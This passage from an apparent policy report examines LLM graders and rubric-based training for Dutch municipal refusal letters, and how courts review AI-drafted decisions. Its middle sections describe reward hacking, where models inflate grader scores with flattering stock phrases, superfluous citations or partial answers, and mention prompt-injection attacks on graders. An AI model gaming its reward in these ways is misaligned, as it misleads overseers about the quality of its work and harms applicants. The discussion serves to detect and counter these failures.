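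Nagl found no study that tested a grader on defensible answers that depart from the expected solution. An authority needs to know how a grader treats such answers, because a refusal can be lawful on a ground that the rubric's author did not think of. The answers in the benchmarks also vary widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank, whereas in a municipality most letters will be fine and a few will have one wrong fact.

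### When the verdict does not follow the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader's verdict depends on the answer at all. They trained a small classifier to predict Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts from the wording of each criterion alone. It scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, on standard measures of accuracy. This was better than chance even after they corrected for the uneven number of passes and fails.

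Part of this may have an innocent explanation, because anyone could guess many verdicts from the criteria. Nearly every refusal letter states some ground, and far fewer answer all of the applicant's arguments. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pairs of answers, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they then kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

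Another small model wrote the opposing answers and criteria, and despite a manual check, some pairs may not have been true opposites. Bagaria and colleagues say limited model capacity doesn't explain the problem, but they can't rule it out because they used only one grader, with 7 billion parameters. A municipality that runs a small open model on its own machines to save money might well pick a grader of this size.

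It can run the same test on its own letters. A lawyer copies a sound refusal and introduces one defect, such as replacing the March income with somebody else's. The grader marks both letters and should fail only the copy. The grader's question may need rewording first, because graders in the experiment on recourse did far better when asked whether a new application would succeed than when asked whether the reasons were correct.

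### Ten thousand letters

Suppose the municipality tests a grader in this way and finds that it catches 80% of defective letters and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It then runs the grader on 10,000 letters, of which 5% are defective.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The grader judges 9,425 letters correctly, or 94.25%. A program that never flagged anything would score 95%, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a grader. Kappa is 0.55, not far below the figure for *LexRubric*, yet more than half of the letters the grader flags are sound.

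If the municipality uses the grader for testing, the share of flagged letters (8.75%) overstates the share of defective ones. Because it knows both error rates, it can correct for this:

Defect rate = (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05

Without the correction, the municipality could easily underestimate the difference between two drafting tools. If only 3% of a second tool's letters were defective, the grader would flag 7.25% of all its letters. The second tool would produce 40% fewer defective letters than the first but get only 17% fewer flags. The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both tools, which the municipality has to check.

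The same grader is quite useful for filtering. Officials read 875 letters closely instead of 10,000 and find 400 of the 500 defects, provided they can recognise them. The other 100 defective letters go out if nobody reads the unflagged ones. They make up 1.1% of the unflagged letters, so a random sample of 500 would contain about five. Reading such a sample every month would show which kinds of defect the grader misses.

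Using the grader as a reward is riskier. The 100 defective letters it misses receive the same reward as sound ones, so training makes letters like them more common. Suppose that after training 8% of letters are defective, and the model has learned to write them so that the grader catches only 40%. The grader then flags 320 defective letters and 460 sound ones. The number of defective letters that get through has risen from 100 to 480, yet total flags have fallen from 875 to 780, which looks like progress.

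### How training finds the blind spots

Researchers call this reward hacking: the model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score J as a sum:

J = r(true) + B + ε

Here r(true) is the real quality of the answer, B is the effect of the grader's biases and ε is random error. Random errors largely cancel out over many answers but biases don't, so a model can score higher by increasing B. Known biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is good.

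A stock sentence such as "We have carefully weighed all your interests" could raise a refusal letter's score for proper care, as the disclaimer in Kémy Adé's letter could have. A model might also cite ten articles where one applies, because a loose check would probably find something relevant among them. Nagl cites studies in which human graders, too, gave higher marks to longer law exams and to answers with more legal jargon.

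Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

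| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the model's apparent improvement late in training was credit the grader gave wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three types, which occurred in similar proportions with both graders. A grader checking for legal defects could make the same mistakes.

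| Grader's mistake | Share | Possible example in a refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The letter states the income limit but not the applicant's income |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The letter never says why the repaid loan counts as income |
| Accepts the right topic instead of the exact point | 29.4% | The letter cites the right statute but an irrelevant article |

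The first type gives drafters another reason to split "states the rule and the deciding facts" into two criteria.

A strong grader did not solve the whole problem. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as grader on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused this, because 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to leave out.

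A legal rubric copied from a list of statutory requirements will have the same imbalance, since statutes mostly prescribe what a decision must contain. The drafter could add penalties for citing provisions that played no part in the decision and for stating facts that are not in the file. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such negative criteria as a next step but did not test them.

### Countermeasures

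The difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B most clearly supports using a better training grader. A developer can also stop training near the point where the panel's scores peak. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the model learns the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of them. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to stop.

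*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at every training step, so that the model can't keep exploiting the same weakness. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, and tests still use the full rubric. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. It raised the scores that a stronger grader gave on questions outside the training data, and only slightly lowered scores on the training rubrics. For a refusal letter, a developer could always keep the items that code checks, such as the objection period, because a model cannot satisfy them with persuasive wording. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the weaknesses in a rubric before any training.

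Showing the grader a few marked examples helps a little. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in grading chemistry exam answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, 54 improved and 32 got worse. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on human marks reached 86.8% on the same task. An authority with a large archive of letters marked by lawyers might therefore do better to train its own grader.

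Nagl proposes that a grader quote the passage that earns each mark, and that code check whether the passage exists. This should reduce credit for unstated content, but it wouldn't catch the sentence about carefully weighed interests, because the letter does contain it. Code can also misread text. Awan and Raza's scoring program reported informal language because it found "lol" in the name of the heart drug carvedilol.

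Graders also need protection against instructions hidden in the text they mark. Nagl cites an experiment in which 56.9% of such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded. A refusal letter may quote the applicant, so some of the text being marked can come from outside the authority. Before using a grader, the authority can hide an instruction in a defective letter and check that the score does not rise.

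For the final test, the developer should use a different grader from the one used in training, and lawyers should mark a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. Planting more defects gives a more precise estimate of the share the grader catches. If it finds 80 out of 100, its true catch rate for that kind of defect is probably between 71% and 87%. The lawyers have to repeat the test after any further training.

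## What is lost when a legal norm becomes a preference

Even if a grader marked every criterion exactly as a judge would, the result could misrepresent the law, because someone has to combine the marks into one number, or replace them with a choice between two letters, before a developer can train a model on them.

### An unlawful letter with the higher score

Suppose a municipality grades two draft refusal letters on five criteria. Letter A is perfect except that it cites a provision that does not permit the refusal. Letter B meets every legal requirement but is hard to read and cold in tone.

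| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct legal basis | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct facts | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Notice of remedies | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Tone | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | 20 in total | 15 / 20 = 0.75 | 13 / 20 = 0.65 |
| **Score with the first three as gates** | | 0 | 0.65 |

The unlawful letter gets the higher weighted score, so training on that score would make letters like it more common. The gates rank the two letters correctly.

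Higher weights could do the same. If each of the three legal criteria weighs 8, a letter with one legal defect scores at most 23 out of 31, and a lawful letter scores at least 24. This works only while a single legal criterion outweighs all the optional ones together. If the municipality later adds 3 points for a telephone number, the optional criteria add up to 10, and an unlawful letter can again outscore a lawful one, which cannot happen with a gate.

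But gates apply to single letters, while training raises the average score over many. Suppose the model can write in a stiff style that is always lawful and always scores 0.65, or in a freer style that produces a perfect letter nine times out of ten and cites the wrong provision the tenth time. The freer style averages 0.90 even with the gates, so training moves the model towards it, and one applicant in ten gets an unlawful refusal. The municipality therefore also needs to limit failures, for example by rejecting any version of the model that fails a gate in more than 1% of test letters. Officials would still have to catch the remaining failures.

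Gates also can't settle a conflict between two duties. A refusal might be based on a neighbour's report that the applicant's partner lives with her. One gate requires the letter to state the facts that decided the case, and another forbids it to identify the neighbour. If nobody else could have seen what the report describes, every letter fails one of the gates and scores 0. A lawyer would ask how much of the report the letter can summarise, or whether an official could confirm the facts independently. The drafter can write a rule for this conflict in advance, but eight gates make 28 pairs that might conflict.

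### Considerations that do not count

The weighted score leaves out what Raz (1999) calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain competing considerations. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, he analyses a rule as a reason to do what it requires, combined with an exclusionary reason.

Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* recounts Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. The cost of a school would normally be a good reason for or against choosing it, but the promise excludes cost from this decision. Colin does not have to show that his son's interests outweigh the fees. A judge who must impose a minimum sentence is in a similar position. The defendant's circumstances may be a real reason for leniency, and the judge may regret the sentence, but the rule bars the judge from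 acting on those circumstances.

In the same way, a pleasant tone improves a letter, but it is no reason to refuse someone without a legal basis. Yet letter A gets 7 points for tone and clarity in the weighted score, enough to make up for the missing legal basis.

Raz treats exclusion as a limit on what may motivate a person. Adams objects that people cannot choose their motives in that way, and argues that exclusion determines which considerations can justify a particular kind of choice. For example, a US criminal court disregards a confession the police obtained illegally, even if the confession is reliable. Adams's version is easier to use in a rubric, because a drafter can control which considerations earn points without knowing anything about a model's motives.

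Some critics think that ordinary weighing can account for all of this. In another of Raz's examples, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment and turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Raz takes her tiredness as a reason not to decide on the merits. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, replies that her decision fits a model of weighing ordinary reasons just as well. Her tiredness makes a mistake more likely, which counts against accepting. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that exclusion in a strong sense is extremely hard to find, and that in any weaker sense it looks the same as weight.

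For a fixed list of criteria, the arithmetic supports the critics, since weights of 8 rank lawful letters above unlawful ones just as gates do. But when somebody adds a criterion, the drafter has to recalculate the weights, while a consideration that the rule excludes stays excluded. Even if Himma is right about how people should reason, a drafter who cannot foresee every criterion has a practical reason to use gates.

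### What a choice between two letters conceals

A preference judgment loses more information than a weighted score. An official might prefer the clearer of two drafts even though it omits that the applicant's €300 was a repaid loan. The training data would record only the choice, not whether the official thought the loan irrelevant, valued clarity more, or overlooked the omission. An authority that refused an application with so little explanation would breach the duty to give reasons.

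*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom alignment discretion, defined as "the latitude afforded to annotators to operationalize alignment principles". An annotator is the person or model that makes the choice. The paper studies two public datasets of paired chatbot answers, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was harmful.

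The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project that had consulted the public, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, if either did. This gave three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** different principles favour different answers.
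- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among them, the human annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. That may be too harsh, because GPT-4o could have misjudged some pairs, and the annotators were not working from these 21 principles. They may have had good reasons that were not on the list, but nobody can check because the datasets do not record the annotators' reasons.

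For the conflicts, the researchers calculated how often the annotators sided with principle c against principle d:

S(c over d) = conflicts in which the annotator sides with c / all conflicts between c and d

They call a principle absolute if this share is 1 against every other principle. The European ban on torture is absolute in this sense, while freedom of expression sometimes has to give way to public safety. For the human annotators of HH-RLHF, no principle was absolute. Rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Free speech and obedience ranked near the bottom, as expected in a dataset about avoiding harm.

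Buyl and colleagues then tested whether models rank the principles as people do. The table shows the share of pairs of principles that a model and the human annotators ranked in opposite order. Identical rankings would give 0%, and unrelated rankings about 50%.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that the researchers trained or fine-tuned on the data | 14–21% | 16% |
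| Llama-3 8B, before and after training on such a reward | 69% → 71% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B, before and after training on such a reward | 39% → 44% | 42% → 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The reward models reproduced the human ranking fairly well, but the language models trained on those rewards moved only slightly closer to it, within the margin of error. These language models are now several generations old, and their choices between two given answers may differ from what they would write themselves. An authority still can't assume that a language model reflects its officials' priorities just because the reward model does.

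An authority can use the same measure on its own officials before training. Suppose it shows them 50 pairs of letters in which the draft with the correct legal basis has the worse tone. They should choose the lawful draft every time. If they choose the friendlier draft in four pairs, S is 46/50, or 0.92, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.4 in the logistic formula for preferences. A share of 1 would require an infinite difference, so a reward of this kind can make legality very important but never absolute. The authority could discuss the four pairs with the officials and correct the labels. It could also keep a gate on the legal basis.

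It could also have officials write a sentence explaining each choice. Buyl and colleagues recommend collecting such explanations. An official might think of the reason only after choosing, but a lawyer could still dispute it.

### Who sets the standard

Parliament wrote the duty to give reasons, and the courts decide what it requires. When a developer trains a model on preferences, the developer and its annotators take over part of that role. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI once selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Kolt and colleagues describe research on legal alignment as partly a response to this shift.

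In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose giving the public a role when the US government selects models. They would separately measure, for fields such as policing and the courts, how closely a model's reasoning resembles the public's, which they call "public reasoning fidelity".

A committee would prepare hypothetical cases, each with the facts and the competing arguments, and keep them secret so that developers could not train on them. A panel drawn by lot to mirror the population concerned would then decide the cases and give its reasons. For a model used in immigration cases, the panel would reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. The models would receive the same material, and the committee would compare their outcomes and reasons with the panel's. A model that reached the panel's outcome for reasons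 the panel rejected would score lower. The model closest to the panel would get a significant preference in procurement.

A new federal commission would run the process. To protect it from political capture, Frazier and Reddie would limit each party to a bare majority of seats and give members staggered six-year terms, as Congress did for the US Sentencing Commission.

Unlike ordinary preference data, this method keeps the reasons and makes clear whose judgement the model should match. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the score rewards similarity to the public, including its mistakes, and that developers would optimise for it. There is no single public view on divisive subjects such as abortion, so Frazier and Reddie would test whether a model represents the competing positions fairly. They also acknowledge that the panel's view on technical subjects may depend on how the experts present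 the facts.

A more basic objection is that an individual's legal right does not depend on majority approval. Suppose a woman is entitled to income support because the law does not count a repaid loan as income, but 70 of the 100 people on a panel think it should. A model that refuses her the support would match the panel's views better than one that grants it.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) raises this objection to alignment methods that adopt the principles most people support. Caputo cites *Barnette*, a 1943 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The court said the Bill of Rights was meant to put certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities". Caputo also draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should give majority opinion less weight when minority rights are at stake.

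Frazier and Reddie reply that their score would only make differences visible, and that officials could decide the law justifies a difference. This reply holds if the government only publishes the score. If the score also counts in procurement, a model that follows the law where public opinion disagrees with it starts at a disadvantage.

Parliament also decides by majority, but it makes general rules in advance, within constitutional limits, and a court then applies them to the woman whether or not people approve of her. An authority could respect this order by testing models for legal compliance first and consulting a panel only on what the law leaves open. A panel would be well placed to decide, for example, whether clarity should earn 4 points and tone 3.

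### Rules without exceptions

Following a rule too strictly can also be unlawful. When a statute gives an English authority a choice, the authority may adopt a policy on how to use it, but must not "fetter its discretion" by refusing to consider exceptions. The leading case is *British Oxygen*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. A ministry could give grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The company lost the case because the ministry had considered its arguments. Lord Reid explained that an authority may have a policy, even one precise enough to amount to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

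Under Article 4:84 of the Awb, an authority must follow its own policy rules, but it must depart from a rule if, because of special circumstances, following it would have consequences for someone that are disproportionate to the rule's purposes. In 2016 the Council of State held that circumstances can be special even if the authority already considered them when it wrote the rule. The article covers only policy rules, so it does not allow a municipality to ignore an income limit in a statute.

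In Raz's terms, a policy rule excludes many ordinary reasons for a different outcome, but not special circumstances. Training can easily remove this exception, because special circumstances are rare. Suppose 2% of files require a departure from the rule, and a developer rewards the model for each correct outcome. The table compares a model that never departs from the rule with one that recognises half of the special cases but also departs wrongly in 2% of the ordinary ones.

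| | Rigid model | Attentive model |
|---|---|---|
| Special cases decided correctly | 0% | 50% |
| Ordinary cases decided correctly | 100% | 98% |
| **All cases decided correctly** | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The rigid model gets the higher reward although it breaches article 4:84 in every case where the exception applies. The developer can avoid this by scoring the two kinds of case separately, as with requests for missing documents. The score is then the rate of correct departures minus the rate of wrong ones, which is 0 for the rigid model and 0.48 for the attentive model.

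Instructions can also turn a practice into a fixed rule. Under article 4:82, an authority can justify a decision by referring to its settled practice only if that practice is set out in a policy rule. An official therefore cannot justify a refusal by citing a rule of thumb that exists only in the model's instructions. The authority has to publish the rule or justify the refusal on the facts of the case.

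A specification could leave decisions on exceptions to officials. It could require the model to point out anything in the application that might make the normal outcome disproportionate, and to send the file to an official with the power to depart from the rule. This comes close to meeting Lord Reid's requirement to listen, provided the official has enough time to consider the file and is not under pressure to confirm the draft.

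### Combining principles with cases

Caputo argues that law and AI alignment share the problem of using general language to guide decisions in situations that nobody foresaw. A developer who tells a model to be "fair" leaves the interpretation to the model. Examples alone do not solve this either, because any two cases have countless similarities and differences, and someone has to say which similarities matter.

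Caputo proposes using principles and cases together. Participants would first choose principles, and a model would generate borderline cases for each one. The participants would then decide whether the principle applies to each case and explain why. Cases that involve several principles would go to participants who had chosen different ones. If they agree on an outcome for different reasons, the outcome can guide later cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such an agreement "incompletely theorized".

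Cases can also restrain very general principles. Caputo recounts Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927. In Sunstein's view, Justice Holmes reasoned from the general public welfare without testing that principle against more specific ones that could also explain the earlier cases. A reward for letters that are "good for society" would leave a grader similar freedom.

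Caputo suggests resolving conflicts between principles with meta-principles, such as a rule that majority opinion counts for less when basic rights are at stake. A meta-principle could also settle the conflict over the neighbour's report, for example by prioritising the applicant's ability to defend herself. Caputo admits it is unclear how developers should train meta-principles into a model, and the proposal as a whole still needs experiments.

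A municipality could try the method on article 4:84. Suppose its policy rule allows one parking permit per household, and a family asks for a second one for the carer of a disabled child. The municipality varies the case and has lawyers decide each version:

| Variation | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carer comes every day and has nowhere else to park | Second permit | Refusal would disrupt necessary care to save one space |
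| Carer comes every day, with free parking across the street | Refusal | The rule causes little hardship |
| Carer comes once a month | Refusal | A visitor's ticket is enough |
| No carer, and the second car is for commuting | Refusal | The rule exists to limit this kind of use |

The first two cases differ only in the available parking, so they show that alternatives matter. A model with these cases in its instructions can compare a new application with them, and the authority can hold back other cases for testing. The reasons also help officials judge circumstances not in the table, such as a carer who comes at night.

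Caputo would give the public a larger role in this process and experts a smaller one. That works for questions about how a chatbot should behave in general, but a public vote cannot determine what article 4:84 requires. For a legal duty, the cases should come from court judgments where they exist, and lawyers should write the rest. Caputo's account of precedent is limited to common law countries, where earlier rulings bind later courts more strictly. Dutch courts usually follow the highest courts in practice, so the method could work in the Netherlands too.

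### Algoprudence

*Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) proposes publishing such case judgments for everyone to use. It calls them *algoprudentie* (algoprudence), after *jurisprudentie*, the Dutch word for case law. They are reasoned judgments on the responsible use of algorithms in specific cases, and different bodies can make them without waiting for a lawsuit.

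The paper argues that the principles on reasons, care and impartial treatment apply to algorithms but are too open-ended to settle practical questions. Courts see few suitable cases, and in those they judge the algorithm only as part of a wider dispute. Detailed statutory rules would soon become too rigid, and the regulator had produced little guidance.

The main example is an algorithm that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select people on income support for reinvestigation. It combined more than 60 characteristics into a risk score that experts could explain only in complex statistical terms. The principle of care requires a suitable method, but it does not specify whether a municipality may use someone's number of children, or an official's rating of their assertiveness, to predict unlawful claims.

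Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, put such questions to a committee of experts and stakeholders. The committee found that a municipality could use algorithmic profiling under strict conditions, preferably alongside manual selection and random samples. It judged Rotterdam's type of algorithm unsuitable because it was too hard to explain, and set a concrete standard for what would be explainable enough. It also listed which characteristics were and were not suitable for selecting people, with a reason for each. Meuwese and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that other municipalities already use the judgment.

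The same format could help with rubrics for letters. If two lawyers disagreed about whether a refusal letter addressed the applicant's main argument, a committee could publish the anonymised letter, the relevant facts and its reasoned opinion. Other municipalities could then use the case to test their graders, and lawyers could write commentaries on it, as they do on court judgments.

Algoprudence would restore the reasons that a preference judgment leaves out and allow for exceptions, but it would not give a committee the authority of a court. Meuwese and colleagues accept that a committee's judgments are not binding, and leave open who may issue them and by what procedure. They expect professionals to need good reasons for departing from a consensus, and courts to be more critical of an authority that ignored an available judgment. This is plausible, but Meuwese and both colleagues have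 roles in Algorithm Audit, and one case is little evidence of how the system would work at scale. An authority should therefore record which of its criteria come from a statute or a court and which come from a committee, so that it knows which it is free to change.

### Judges also weigh and disagree

One objection to this comparison is that it makes the law look more orderly than it is. Judges also balance interests, and article 4:84 requires a judgement about what is disproportionate. Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or do not, from principles, which have weight. Caputo recounts that Dworkin also conceded that each judge relies on a partly personal idea of the law, so that some judgments are "a matter of feel or instinct". In all the US appeals cases used to test the stability of models, the judges had disagreed with each other.

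The objection is right that weighing is not in itself a loss. Where the law requires an authority to balance interests, a score may be closer to the law than a pass/fail gate. But an applicant cannot appeal against the weight that a supplier's reward gave to tone. When a judge balances interests, the judge has to explain the balance in a published judgment that the losing party can read and usually appeal, and a later court can take a different view.

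Scale also matters. Buyl and colleagues observe that precedents develop one case at a time, which leaves room for review and correction, while a developer's choices can affect millions of conversations at once. A mistaken weight would affect every letter the municipality sends, whereas a lower court's mistake first affects only the parties.

The municipality can also correct its mistakes on a larger scale than a court can. If the woman wins her objection over the repaid loan, officials can reopen the files of people who had the same problem but never objected, which a court could not do on its own initiative.

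## How courts review decisions drafted with AI

A court judges one decision at a time, and only after someone has challenged it, whereas an authority can test its drafting tool on thousands of letters. If the woman loses her objection over the €300 and appeals, the judge must decide whether the municipality could lawfully refuse her income support. Which software drafted the refusal matters only if knowing it helps the judge decide that question.

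### What a court examines and what it can order

A reviewing court looks at the decision, the reasons for it and the documents behind it. Article 8:42 of the Awb obliges a Dutch authority to send the court the documents that relate to the case. In a May 2026 ruling about a fine under the minimum wage law, reported by Rechtspraak, the Council of State held that these are in principle all documents that the authority has or had at its disposal and that could matter to the points still in dispute. They do not include documents that third parties hold and the authority does not have at its disposal.

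How strictly a court reviews a decision depends on the country and the kind of question. English courts ask whether the authority misread the law, acted unfairly or reached a conclusion that no reasonable authority could have reached. The Federal Court of Canada starts from the decision-maker's reasons, reads them together with the record and asks whether they justify the outcome. Dutch courts decide for themselves whether the authority got the facts and the law right, but they are more restrained where the law leaves the authority a choice. They may be becoming less restrained in benefit cases. The law firm Stibbe (2026) reports that the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, will review authorities' policies more strictly.

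A court that finds a decision unlawful usually sets it aside and sends the case back. The woman would then get a new decision, which might be another refusal with better reasons. Under article 8:72, a Dutch court can also annul a decision but leave its legal consequences in place, or settle the matter itself. In one case, the Federal Court of Canada held that a decision on a deferral request was unreasonable but declined to send the request back for a new decision.

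These tests do not require a judge to consider whether buying a language model was a good idea. The law largely lets an authority choose its own working methods, and the judge sees one file, with no information about how the alternatives would have performed. The parties also limit the dispute, because a Dutch court rules on the grounds the appellant raises. Most appellants want the refusal overturned and have no view on procurement.

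### Canada's Chinook cases

Canadian courts have dealt most often with the argument that using software makes a decision unlawful. The immigration department processes many applications with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the case management system more conveniently. According to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), the department maintains that Chinook does not use AI or recommend decisions. Chinook does, however, offer officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt.

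In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man challenged the department's refusal of his work permit, arguing that AI had made the decision. The Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. The test was whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, and "to hold otherwise would elevate process over substance". Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody had explained to the court how the tool, Chinook, worked. The ruling is therefore poor evidence about Chinook, but its reasoning would apply equally to a language model.

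Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer had refused a study permit in stock phrases that apparently came from Chinook. The court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical given the facts, not because they used stock phrases. In *Khosravi*, decided about the same time, the officer had not engaged with the applicant's study plan. The judge did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

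*Mehrara* (2024) shows how little an applicant may learn about the software. An officer had refused a study permit partly because the course did not seem to fit the career of a self-employed 38-year-old, and the court set this aside because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence to the contrary. The applicants had also wanted to see three kinds of material from Chinook. As Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* recounts, the judge held that none of it had to be in the record:

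- **The officer's working notes** were evidence of the officer's thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to a review of the reasons.
- **The spreadsheet** only arranged information from elsewhere.
- **The risk indicators** had played no part, since the system had flagged none in this application and the officer did not know what they were.

The judge did warn that systematically deleting such material is not best practice.

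Later rulings have kept the threshold high. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant inferred that software had made the decision because her relatives had received similar refusals. The court replied that the relatives had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no proof that the officer had used Chinook, and the court said that an applicant needs "clear evidence" that its use made a decision unfair or unreasonable. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that this may become a new standard of proof, and that applicants may have to hire an IT expert to meet it. The threshold is hard to meet because applicants must prove the tool's effect while the department holds the information, as Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability*.

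The Canadian approach works when the reasons show signs that a tool was used. The applicants in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* could point to stock phrases that did not answer what they had written. A language model can easily write a refusal that mentions the applicant's study plan and her career, even if the officer has read neither. An applicant can prove less from the letter alone when it is better drafted, so disclosure matters more with these models than it did with Chinook.

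### Disclosing how the system works

Dutch courts have asked more of authorities. The leading ruling, from 17 May 2017, concerned an environmental group's challenge to permits for six farms, over nitrogen near protected nature areas. The rules required everyone to calculate the nitrogen with one official program, AERIUS (Raad van State [Council of State], 2017). A farm's legal position could therefore depend on a calculation that its neighbours could not follow.

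The court found a risk that people would be unable to understand or check such partly automated decisions because they could not see the choices, data and assumptions behind them. This could put the parties in unequal positions and make the court's work harder. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, summarises the resulting duty as one to disclose these choices, data and assumptions completely, in time and on the authority's own initiative. The Council of State repeated this in a second AERIUS ruling in July 2018. A month later, the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to computer valuations of homes for tax, and warned that without such disclosure the owner would face a "black box".

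The AERIUS duty improves on the Canadian approach by covering decisions that are only partly automated and by not requiring the applicant to prove first that the software did something wrong. How the duty applies to a language model is less certain. Anyone with the inputs to AERIUS could run the calculation again and look for an error. If a municipality discloses the instructions and documents it gave a language model, an expert can see whether they contain a hidden rule or omit the woman's message about the loan. The expert still cannot derive the refusal from those materials.

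The model's task probably matters too. If an official decides first and the model only words the letter, there is little to disclose. A model that proposes the outcome or selects the facts is closer to AERIUS. In its report *Digitalisering*, the Council of State (Raad van State) asked whether the existing norms are sufficient for reviewing algorithmic decisions. The *Kroniek van het algemeen bestuursrecht* (2025), a review of developments in Dutch administrative law, still listed verifiability for citizens and courts among the open questions.

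### Data protection rights

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice are often cited alongside AERIUS, but they rest on data protection law. That law gives people rights against whoever processes their personal data, whether a company or a public authority, and breaching it does not automatically invalidate an administrative decision.

*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would cover neither company, since the agency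 left the loan decision to the bank and a person at the bank signed it.

A benefits tool that gives applicants a fraud score could fall under the reasoning in *SCHUFA* even if an official takes the final decision. A drafted refusal is a harder case, because the score in *SCHUFA* was a prediction about a person, while a draft may only apply an income limit. But if officials sign nearly every draft that recommends refusal, the recommendation may determine the outcome as much as the credit score did.

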